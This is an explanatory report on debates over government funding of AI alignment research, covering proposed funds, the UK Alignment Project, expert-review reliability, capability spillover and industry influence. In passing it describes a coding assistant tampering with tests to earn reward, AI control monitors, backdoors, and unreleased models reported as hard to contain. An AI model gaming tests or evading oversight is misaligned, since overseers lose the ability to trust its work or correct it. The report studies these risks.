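# Critiques of major public funding for AI alignment and safety research

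## What public money goes to AI alignment research, and why do some want more?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. For most of its history, charities and AI companies paid for it. Since 2023 several governments have funded some too, mostly through new institutes that also test AI models. Some researchers and policy analysts now want governments to spend many times more. Some opponents think the dangers of AI are exaggerated, while others think they are so grave that research grants are a distraction.

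### The research and its neighbours

Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output scores well by some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A model can score well in ways that nobody wanted. For example, a coding assistant rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests instead of writing good programs. Such a fault is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it matters much more in a system that works unsupervised for days and holds the passwords to a company's servers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models and funds research, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It thinks today's methods of training and control will probably be inadequate for future systems, citing signs from small-scale experiments that advanced AI could act unpredictably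 or work against its intended objectives.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a call for grant applications, defines the field by two questions: how to prevent an AI system from carrying out a dangerous action even when it attempts one, and how to design a system that doesn't attempt one. Researchers call the first problem AI control, and a solution might be a separate program that watches an AI agent's actions and can halt it. The second requires changing how systems are trained, or at least understanding when training goes wrong. For example, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford University has a grant to build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

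AI ethics is a different subject, concerned with fairness, privacy and the treatment of the people a system affects. A face-recognition system can do exactly what the police intend and still intrude on everyone who walks past the camera. Cybersecurity protects computers and networks from attackers, whether or not they use AI. Testing models for dangerous abilities, which takes up much of the AI Security Institute's effort, is also distinct from alignment research. In one test, the institute measured the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify. Two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments need such results to plan their cyber defences, but measuring a model's abilities does not make it behave better.

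The wider term AI safety research covers alignment, this sort of testing and defences against misuse. The boundaries between these are unclear. For example, some people class work on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, as alignment, while others class it as security, and the choice affects every spending figure in this field.

### Why companies might spend too little

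The case for public money is that a method for keeping AI under control is close to what economists call a public good. Once someone publishes it, any developer can use it without leaving less for the others, and it protects millions of people who never paid for it. A company that funds the research therefore collects only part of the return. It will still do some, because customers want products that follow instructions, but it has much less reason to pay for work on systems that do not exist yet or on failures that would mainly harm outsiders. Governments also have a reason to underfund the research, since work that British taxpayers fund protects Indonesians too, which is one reason advocates like the idea of an international fund.

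Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, argue for public funding of AI research in general. They write that markets are ill suited to ideas without a direct financial incentive, and that companies often care more about market share than about privacy or security. Their historical example is reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward that is now central to the major AI systems. Andrew Barto, one of its founders, received US National Science Foundation grants for work going back to the 1990s. They also note that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. Alignment is only one of seven open problems on their list, and they wrote for the Computing Research Association, whose members would receive much of the money. The economic reasoning does not depend on who offers it,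 but it doesn't show how much companies underspend on alignment. The shortfall could be a factor of two or of fifty, and philanthropists may already have made up part of it.

### Fox's Global Alignment Fund

One analyst, Philip Fox, who works on AI policy at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, did propose an amount. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) called for a Global Alignment Fund that governments would finance, at least at first. He presented it as something politicians could manage while regulation was out of reach. He left its form open. It could be a source of direct grants, a set of tax credits for companies that do alignment research, or a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

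Fox's baseline is a ceiling on worldwide spending on alignment. He took an existing estimate of at most $176 million a year from philanthropy, industry and academia, added $100 million for the government AI safety institutes, and allowed a generous margin of error to reach $400 million. For comparison, venture capitalists put $131.5 billion into AI start-ups in 2024, more than three hundred times as much. Fox's definition of alignment is also broad, covering jailbreaks, AI control and more or less anything else that increases society's control over powerful AI.

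He then looked at eleven countries that had set up an AI safety or security institute or committed to one, among them the United States, the UK, Germany, India and Japan. Their combined GDP is around $60 trillion. Fox assumed that they devote between 0.65% of GDP (India) and 4.93% (South Korea) to research and development, and that governments pay about a fifth of the bill. He does not print the average, but 3% reproduces his answer:

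$60 trillion × 3% × 20% × 1% = $3.6 billion a year

The eleven countries spend about $1.8 trillion on research and development. Governments supply $360 billion of that, and Fox wants 1% of the government share, or $3.6 billion. Adding this to the $400 million he estimates the world was already spending brings the total to $4 billion, which he calls an "almost 10x" increase. The amount raised depends on the average share of GDP he assumes countries spend on research and development. If the average were 2%, the fund would raise $2.4 billion, still six times his estimate of existing world spending.

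The baseline is now badly out of date. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder in the field. Its September 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, not far below Fox's upper figure for the entire world in a year.

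The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from the grant-making platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November, lists thirteen funders whose giving totals about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Adding Fox's $3.6 billion to the 2026 figure would roughly triple world spending, but that multiple is uncertain. The list counts some money twice, because funders give to one another, and a good part of the money pays for policy work and training. Removing both would raise the multiple. The list also omits what governments and AI companies spend on their own research, and including that would lower it. A tenfold rise is now plausible only under a very narrow count of technical alignment work.

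Fox did not assume that the problem has a solution. He argued that if a large and concerted effort produced nothing, governments would at least have learnt something important. That argument is fair, provided that someone can tell whether the research has failed or is only progressing slowly.

### The Alignment Project

The closest existing program to Fox's fund is the UK's Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million. Taxpayers provide only part of that, because charities and AI companies support the project alongside public bodies in the UK, Canada and Australia. OpenAI alone gave £5.6 million.

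The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants then worked with its staff on their budgets, their plans and their "theory of change", an account of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals and chose 60. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The institute can also provide cloud computing and advice from its own researchers.

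The projects vary widely. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember and deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which they hope will let developers predict, and perhaps steer, what kind of model it produces.

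About one application in thirteen succeeded. AISI sees the response as grounds for optimism about the field, and it does suggest that more people want to do this work than the fund could support. But it gives little evidence that they could use billions. Funding all 101 shortlisted proposals at the average grant would have cost about £45 million, a tiny fraction of what Fox had in mind. A permanent fund without the £1 million cap would presumably attract bigger proposals, so the first round doesn't set an upper limit on how much researchers could use.

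In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. The AI Security Institute has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer further academic grants.

### Public budgets in 2026

Britain has other schemes. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research within the institute's remit. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and on formal verification, which uses proof to check that a system meets its specification.

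Apart from grant schemes like these, official figures seldom separate alignment from related work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and technical standards. The same package includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes. None of these items mentions alignment by name, and it is unknown how much of AISI's new money will go to it. A month later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) put the Budget's contribution at £500 million, on top of an earlier £200 million. That total covers tests of frontier models (the most capable at a given time), AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

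Figures for other governments are smaller, and several are old. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a survey by a European think tank, gives $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024/25 and €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office. The AI Office is largely a regulator, so its budget is a poor guide to European spending on alignment. The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that Canada pledged C$1 million to the Alignment Project. Four Canadian teams in the project receive up to C$165,000 a year, according to Brooks's *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety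 initiative* (2026).

Governments commit far larger sums to using AI. In July 2026, US agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department-led effort to speed up scientific research with AI across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while the White House expects total federal science funding to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The commitment is more than Fox hoped to raise from eleven governments in a year and over a hundred times the value of the Alignment Project, so a government that wanted to spend money on Fox's scale clearly could.

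Critics give different reasons why governments should not spend it on alignment:

- Officials would pick the wrong research, or let the money drift to other purposes under a safety label. Sceptics of state-run science argue this, as do some safety researchers.
- Research done for safety would also make AI systems more powerful. This worry is strongest inside the safety field itself.
- Outside researchers would depend on AI companies for access to their models, and the companies would gain most from the results. Critics of the industry's political influence press this point.
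- The research is unnecessary. Accelerationists, who hold that faster AI development is good and that safety efforts mostly obstruct it, say so, and so do scientists who regard the feared dangers as speculative.
- Grants are a poor replacement for binding rules. Campaigners for regulation, or for a halt to the development of frontier models, take this view.

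## Can governments choose useful research and keep the money on alignment?

Some of the strongest opposition to public funding comes from people who fear AI and want alignment solved. In 2023, when charities in the field were short of money, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, asked why so few people were asking politicians for funds. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that he would "take a lack of funding" over public money. He gave his reasons over several comments in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (Wentworth, 2023), and they are the fullest version of the claim that governments would choose badly.

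### Wentworth's argument

Another commenter asked how $100 billion a year could leave the field worse off. Wentworth replied that a politician who controls the budget will almost never understand alignment, and so will either distribute the money for political reasons or defer to whoever passes for an expert. The sudden funding, he said, would also attract people whose projects are about alignment in name only, and he expected them to make up more than 90% of the field before long.

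Wentworth thinks typical researchers, rather than the best ones, decide which work becomes popular in a technical field. For example, the best psychologists knew enough statistics to spot a worthless study, but the median psychologist of the early 2010s did not, and many famous results later failed to replicate. Once most projects are weak, the people running them pass for experts, set the standards for success and advise on the next round of grants. Good work may still get funded, but outsiders can no longer identify it.

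Cancer research has also received huge sums, and Wentworth suspects that cutting its funding tenfold would do patients little harm. He concedes that the field has still made steady progress, because clinical trials eventually show whether a drug works. Alignment has no such test, because the systems that worry researchers most don't exist yet, and a model that behaves well in a laboratory today may not do so when it is more capable and has more to gain from misbehaving.

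Several people in the discussion disagreed. One replied that these problems come from a field's size and the difficulty of its subject, regardless of who funds it, and that in their experience private grantmakers seldom examine the technical details either. They offered French mathematics as a counterexample. The French state funds an unusually large number of permanent posts, and by their count France had won 13 of the 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the United States. Another commenter pointed to machine learning, a huge field with a lot of public funding, whose leading conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions.

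Neither mathematics nor machine learning is much like alignment. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas an alignment paper can contain flawless mathematics that has no bearing on real AI systems. Machine-learning researchers can usually measure whether a new method beats the old one. The comparison with machine learning is fairer for the many alignment projects that are also machine-learning experiments. Wentworth accepted that such experiments can lay useful foundations, but he argued that people will stop failures they can see coming, even without a special research programme. In his view, the failures that might kill people are therefore the ones nobody has a test for, and a field that rewards measurable progress would neglect them.

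The first half of that answer is overstated. Companies have known about jailbreaks for years and still can't reliably prevent them, so a visible problem may still need a lot of research. The second half is harder to dismiss.

Wentworth's example of $100 billion is also about 28 times the $3.6 billion a year that Fox proposed, and a smaller fund that grew gradually would give reviewers more time to learn. Wentworth was unsure that careless funding would do harm, leaving aside its effect on AI capabilities. He was confident only that it would achieve at most a tenth of what simple multiplication suggests. At a tenth, Fox's fund would be poor value for money, but it would still add the equivalent of $360 million of research a year, about a fifth of what the main private funders expect to give in 2026.

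### How well can anyone judge the research?

Two studies from August 2026 test parts of this dispute. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research, which required measuring how much human experts agree. An AI model wrote the proposals. Four experienced safety researchers then scored each batch from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

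Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgements they held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these at 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time.

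Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, but others were about whether a technique would work at all. This is awkward for any funder that relies on expert review, including charities. It does not mean that grant panels choose at random, because one AI model wrote all the proposals, and they may have been closer in quality than the 800 applications to the Alignment Project, some of which were presumably easy to reject. The results also suggest an easy improvement: having reviewers argue with each other before they vote. But the 77% figure measures agreement, and experts who agree can all be wrong, as Wentworth expects in a field full of weak projects.

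Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied problems that are much easier to score. They set AI agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

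Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, typically within a working day. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

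So some alignment research does have feedback good enough for a machine to make progress with little guidance. But Chen and colleagues picked faults that already had public tests, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Wentworth's worry still applies to that research.

The study also suggests that grants for people to do some of the measurable work are now bad value, because agents can do it so cheaply. Money for new tests would go further. An agent has no score to improve when a fault has no benchmark, and when Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark for a fault, the resulting methods did not generalise. Someone has to discover the next fault and devise several good ways to measure it. Proposals for this work are the hardest to judge, so public funders would depend more on the quality of their reviewers.

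### The AI Security Institute's record

A government needs competent staff and consistent practices to do this well, and the AI Security Institute offers the best evidence on both. It handled the Alignment Project's second round poorly, giving no reason for backing away from a round it had promised for summer 2026. Mathematicians deciding whether to move into alignment need several years of predictable income, so a cancelled round gives them a good reason to stay in mathematics.

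The institute also lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had joined from Google DeepMind. He returned to California to found an alignment research non-profit, now called Resolution. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, roughly four times the Alignment Project's budget. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, while AISI took about seven months from launching its fund to naming the winners.

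The comparison is a little unfair to AISI. Its staff had to review hundreds of applications from around the world and account for taxpayers' money, while Coefficient Giving was funding one well-known scientist. Coefficient Giving also took a risk by placing its largest ever AI safety grant with a single new organisation, and a minister would struggle to defend such a grant if it failed. Still, speed matters a lot when Irving's organisation thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

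By his own account in *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) was leaving the institute for family reasons, not because of bureaucracy. He called it his favourite job to date and thought that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen, because a team that gets results by working differently is given more freedom. He was staying on as an adviser and hoping to recruit his successor, which gave him reasons to describe AISI favourably. But AISI still had more than a hundred technical staff in October, according to the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

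Britain has therefore shown that a state can hire people who understand the subject, which weakens Wentworth's assumption that politicians must fund blindly. But it hasn't shown that a state can sustain a grant programme beyond one round.

### What counts as safety spending?

Good reviewers are little help if the money goes to other work. Definitional dilution happens when a budget's stated purpose widens until little of the money pays for alignment research. Some people saw a warning of this when AISI changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. Technology secretary Peter Kyle's statement to Parliament that month, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), stressed national security and protecting citizens from crime. But the institute launched the Alignment Project five months later, so it didn't abandon alignment after the name change.

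The budget figures give critics more to work with. HM Treasury announced four items under the heading of AI security on 24 October 2026, which add up to £415 million:

| Item | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | 40% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 29% |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million | 17% |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 14% |

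Only the institute's share could plausibly pay for alignment research, which caps alignment funding at £120 million. Alignment will get less than that, because the same money also pays for testing and technical standards. If AISI split it equally between research, testing and standards, all research, including alignment, would get £40 million, just under a tenth of the package. That would still exceed the Alignment Project's £27 million. The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million has to last. Over four years, the full amount would be £30 million a year.

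The Treasury never promised the £415 million to alignment, so none of this is a diversion of funds. It is, however, evidence of how ministers choose to spend money on AI risk in general. The same preference appears in policy. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names loss of control, in which AI systems evade human oversight, as a danger to hospitals and utilities. The proposed responses are changes to a cyber-security bill, better reporting of near misses and plans for handling incidents. These would help contain a misaligned system but wouldn't make one less likely.

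There is a serious case for a broad remit. Britain cannot make foreign developers use its alignment research, and anyone can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Vaccines and secure hospital computers protect people in either case. A broad remit may also help alignment research keep its political support. Irving noted that AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model attracted wide attention within the British government and other governments. By his account of how the institute earned its freedom, such work gives it room for research whose benefits are distant.

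Some researchers want a different kind of breadth, with safety and AI ethics treated as one field and funded together. They argue that biased or intrusive systems harm people now, and that an institution that can't get a company to fix a discriminatory hiring tool is unlikely to control a more powerful system. The two areas also overlap technically. Social bias and privacy violations were among the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied, and their agents reduced both in the same way as deception and power seeking.

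Within a shared budget, research on harms that have victims today tends to get funded ahead of research on harms that may never occur. A government can reduce the risk of alignment losing out by giving it a separate budget line and publishing the amount spent. Spending on cyber defence and biosecurity could then grow without anyone mistaking it for spending on alignment.

### Research that makes AI more powerful

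A separate budget line would still not guarantee that the research makes anyone safer. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary progress in AI capability as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a way to detect it. They took a group of language models, collected their results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and reduced these to one capability score per model. The score was the first principal component, which is the weighted average that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. For each safety benchmark they then calculated:

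capability correlation = correlation, across models, between capability score and safety score

A correlation close to 1 means that more capable models almost always look safer too, while one near zero means that capability and safety scores have little to do with each other. Many of the safety benchmarks then in use had a high correlation, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. More capable models did worse on others, such as a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

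A funder who pays for higher scores on a benchmark like TruthfulQA may be paying for improvements that would have come with the next generation of models anyway. That would waste money, but the correlation between scores and general capability doesn't alone prove that the research is fake, because a model that knows more will make fewer false statements.

More recent results are somewhat reassuring. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study improved safety scores in models whose size and original training stayed fixed, so bigger models cannot explain the gains. However, the researchers disqualified a method only if it made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, not if it made the model better. That rule is sensible for a company selling a product, but a funder worried about acceleration would need to check for increases as well.

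Capability spillover, the extent to which safety research also makes AI more powerful, is a more serious concern than waste. Wentworth gave it as a major reason to expect public funding to do net harm. The argument is that customers pay more for systems that follow instructions, so better alignment brings in revenue, which pays for more powerful systems. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly as a contribution to alignment, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. If a grant advances alignment by six months but brings dangerous systems forward by eight, the world has two months less to prepare.

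This concern applies to at least one Alignment Project grant. According to the AI Security Institute, Silverstein and Ganguli will try to make training more predictable and will also examine whether a change to the model's design can make it converge faster and perform better. Any developer would like those improvements, whether or not it cares about safety. LawZero's project is a counterexample, since its researchers are training one component to have as little agency as possible.

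Wentworth did not estimate the size of the effect, and the sums suggest that it is usually small. If all $3.6 billion of Fox's fund went to capability research, it would add less than 3% to what venture capitalists alone invested in AI start-ups in 2024. The same amount spent on alignment would roughly triple the world's spending on it. But an idea's effect isn't proportional to the money spent on it. Training models on human feedback cost little to develop and had enormous commercial consequences, and one more idea like it could outweigh the benefits of many harmless grants.

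Funders could try to screen for such cases, but none of AISI's published criteria for the first round directly concerns spillover. The institute could ask applicants how a developer might use their results to build stronger models, and favour work such as monitoring, which adds less to a model's abilities. It could also write limits into its grants. Resolution already says it will do no large training runs.

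Forecasts of spillover will often be wrong, since experts agree so little even on which proposals are good. Spillover is easier to measure afterwards. A grantee could run capability tests before and after applying a new method, and the funder could delay publication if the scores rose sharply. Those tests would miss methods that make a model reliable enough to sell without making it more capable. Wentworth's objection is strongest there, and funders cannot screen out this commercial effect without also rejecting research that makes AI systems dependable.

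## Would publicly funded research depend on the AI companies and serve their interests?

The companies that would profit from more dependable AI also control most of what outsiders need to study it: the biggest computers, the inner workings of the best models, and the models they haven't released. Critics of the industry's political influence fear that publicly funded researchers would have to work on the companies' terms, and that a government relying on the companies' help would become reluctant to restrain them.

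### What university researchers lack

Computing power is the easiest shortage to measure. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. Four GPUs are enough for experiments on a small open-weight model, but far too few to repeat the long reinforcement-learning runs that companies use. A university team therefore can't watch a fault such as deception emerge at full scale, or check that a remedy still works at that scale.

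Public computing schemes help a little. A US pilot, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicted that efforts to widen access to computing were "unlikely to meaningfully mitigate" the divide in AI research.

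It is less clear how much the shortage of computing power harms the research. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers and found that those using more computing power tended to get more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading conferences on language processing. Both findings can be true, and citations are a poor guide to whether a paper made AI safer.

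White-box access, meaning permission to examine a model's internal workings, is harder to buy. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that nobody can properly vouch for a model by questioning it from outside. Casper is also a co-author of a more detailed guide by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which distinguishes three levels of access:

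- With black-box access, a researcher can only enter text and read the output. That is enough to find a jailbreak, but not to rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, because nobody can try every input.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal activity and permission to train it further on the researcher's own data. Extra training can reveal a dangerous ability that the model normally refuses to show.
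- White-box access lets the researcher see and alter all of the internal activity and choose a new training objective. Someone looking for internal signs that a model is lying needs something close to this.

Companies have reasons to be careful about giving researchers deeper access, which makes it easier to copy a model or find ways around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting researchers run approved operations remotely.

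Outside testers also get little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new methods or repeat a test that failed. AISI and Apollo are also among the best-connected outsiders. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access is at the developer's discretion, and its examples of deeper access involve government institutes and two non-profits, Apollo and METR. A government grant doesn't secure that access for a university team.

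The last shortage is legal protection. Researchers who study jailbreaks may break a product's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban people who do this research in good faith. The terms on which academics get access are still vague. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten schemes that give researchers AI models or computing. Six did not state how long access would last, and five to seven, depending on how the terms are read, did not state who was liable for the use of these resources.

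Universities can create obstacles too. Lavinda won 25 places on a company's plan for scientists and asked her university whether her team could use them. Eighteen days later, when she stopped counting, she had received only an automated ticket.

### What outsiders can do anyway

Geoffrey Irving used to accept much of this argument. When he joined AISI, he thought that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls that "a bad take". He grants that experiments go most smoothly inside a company if they need full-scale reinforcement learning or full white-box access to the most capable models. But he thinks company researchers come to see this work as the important part, and so try only a narrow range of strategies, partly out of groupthink.

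Irving was about to start an independent research organisation, so he had an interest in saying this. But OpenAI, which has the opposite interest, says much the same. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and that outsiders can explore ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. The Alignment Project funds a good deal of research like this, in subjects such as complexity theory and game theory. Researchers can prove theorems without anyone's permission, but they may well need access to a real AI system to find out whether those theorems apply to it.

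Researchers can also get around the companies by using open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power has white-box access to them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. A model three months behind is good enough for studying most questions about how current AI systems work. But running a model that large takes far more than four GPUs, so the computing shortage limits this option too. Also, a fault caused by one company's training methods may not appear in another company's model.

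The three-month figure also leaves out models that companies have not released. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Alignment researchers are most concerned about these systems, and no open-weight model is a close substitute. AISI still tests the most capable models before deployment, according to a ministerial answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But if a company uses a model only internally, a test timed to its release may never happen.

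Even unusually good access comes with conditions. Anthropic let METR study internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and published a report with the commercially sensitive parts removed. The House of Commons business committee asked for the full version. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied under the same title that day and asked for a confidential copy instead.

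There is no sign that Anthropic changed METR's conclusions, which the company calls serious. But Anthropic decides who can check them, and a university team with a public grant would probably have less bargaining power than a parliamentary committee.

### How companies could influence public funders

Regulatory capture occurs when public policy is steered towards the interests of the industry it is meant to oversee. Critics describe several ways this could happen to a research programme. (Accelerationists make the same charge against safety advocates.) Showing that any of them has happened requires evidence that a public body depends on a company, meaning the company could reward or punish it, and that the body made a different decision as a result. Dependence is often easy to show, but its effect on decisions is much harder to establish.

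OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, enough for a dozen average grants. The UK government says Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, and it lists a Google DeepMind scientist among the seven people on the advisory board. OpenAI says its grant does not influence the selection process and only lets AISI fund more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. If so, OpenAI had little chance to steer the first round.

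A later round would be more exposed to donor influence, because officials planning it would know that a large donor such as OpenAI could decline to give again. They might hesitate to support research that embarrassed the company, even if it never pressured them. This is a real form of dependence, but nothing published so far suggests that it has changed a decision.

In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccine development. It will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is giving up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

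Two companies are supplying up to two-thirds of the laboratory's resources, mostly in a form it can spend only on their products. If the £200 million reflects list prices, the gift costs them less, and a laboratory that builds its tools around their models will find it expensive to switch. Having two suppliers reduces that risk, and Google DeepMind may become a third. The laboratory will also mostly use the models as tools rather than investigate them. The same arrangement would be much worse for alignment research, where the scientists' job would be to find flaws in the donor's product.

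**Hiring officials.** Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, which supports the Alignment Project. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he planned to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could remain chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company, according to the science minister, McDonald (2026). He was to manage Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America, and ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

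Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). On 6 September, four days after the news became public, Clifford decided to resign, and he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Nobody alleged wrongdoing, and Anthropic said he had not been involved in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company.

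Parliament's scrutiny was inconclusive. Onwurah wanted to see the government's assessment of the conflict, and in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked ministers to publish it. McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September, summarising the assessment but not reproducing it. He also set out terms for Clifford's final weeks, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic, and promised a review of how his department handles such conflicts.

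By then a government reorganisation had narrowed the official remit of Onwurah's committee to the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). That left Byrne's committee to oversee ARIA's parent department. Neither committee appeared to have published a verdict by early December.

The case is good evidence that officials underestimated how the conflict would look, but not that ARIA funded anything differently. It also can't settle the worry that officials who hope to work for an AI company one day will be lenient with the industry beforehand. The campaigner Tom Brake warned that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company may weaken the government's position when it next argues for caution.

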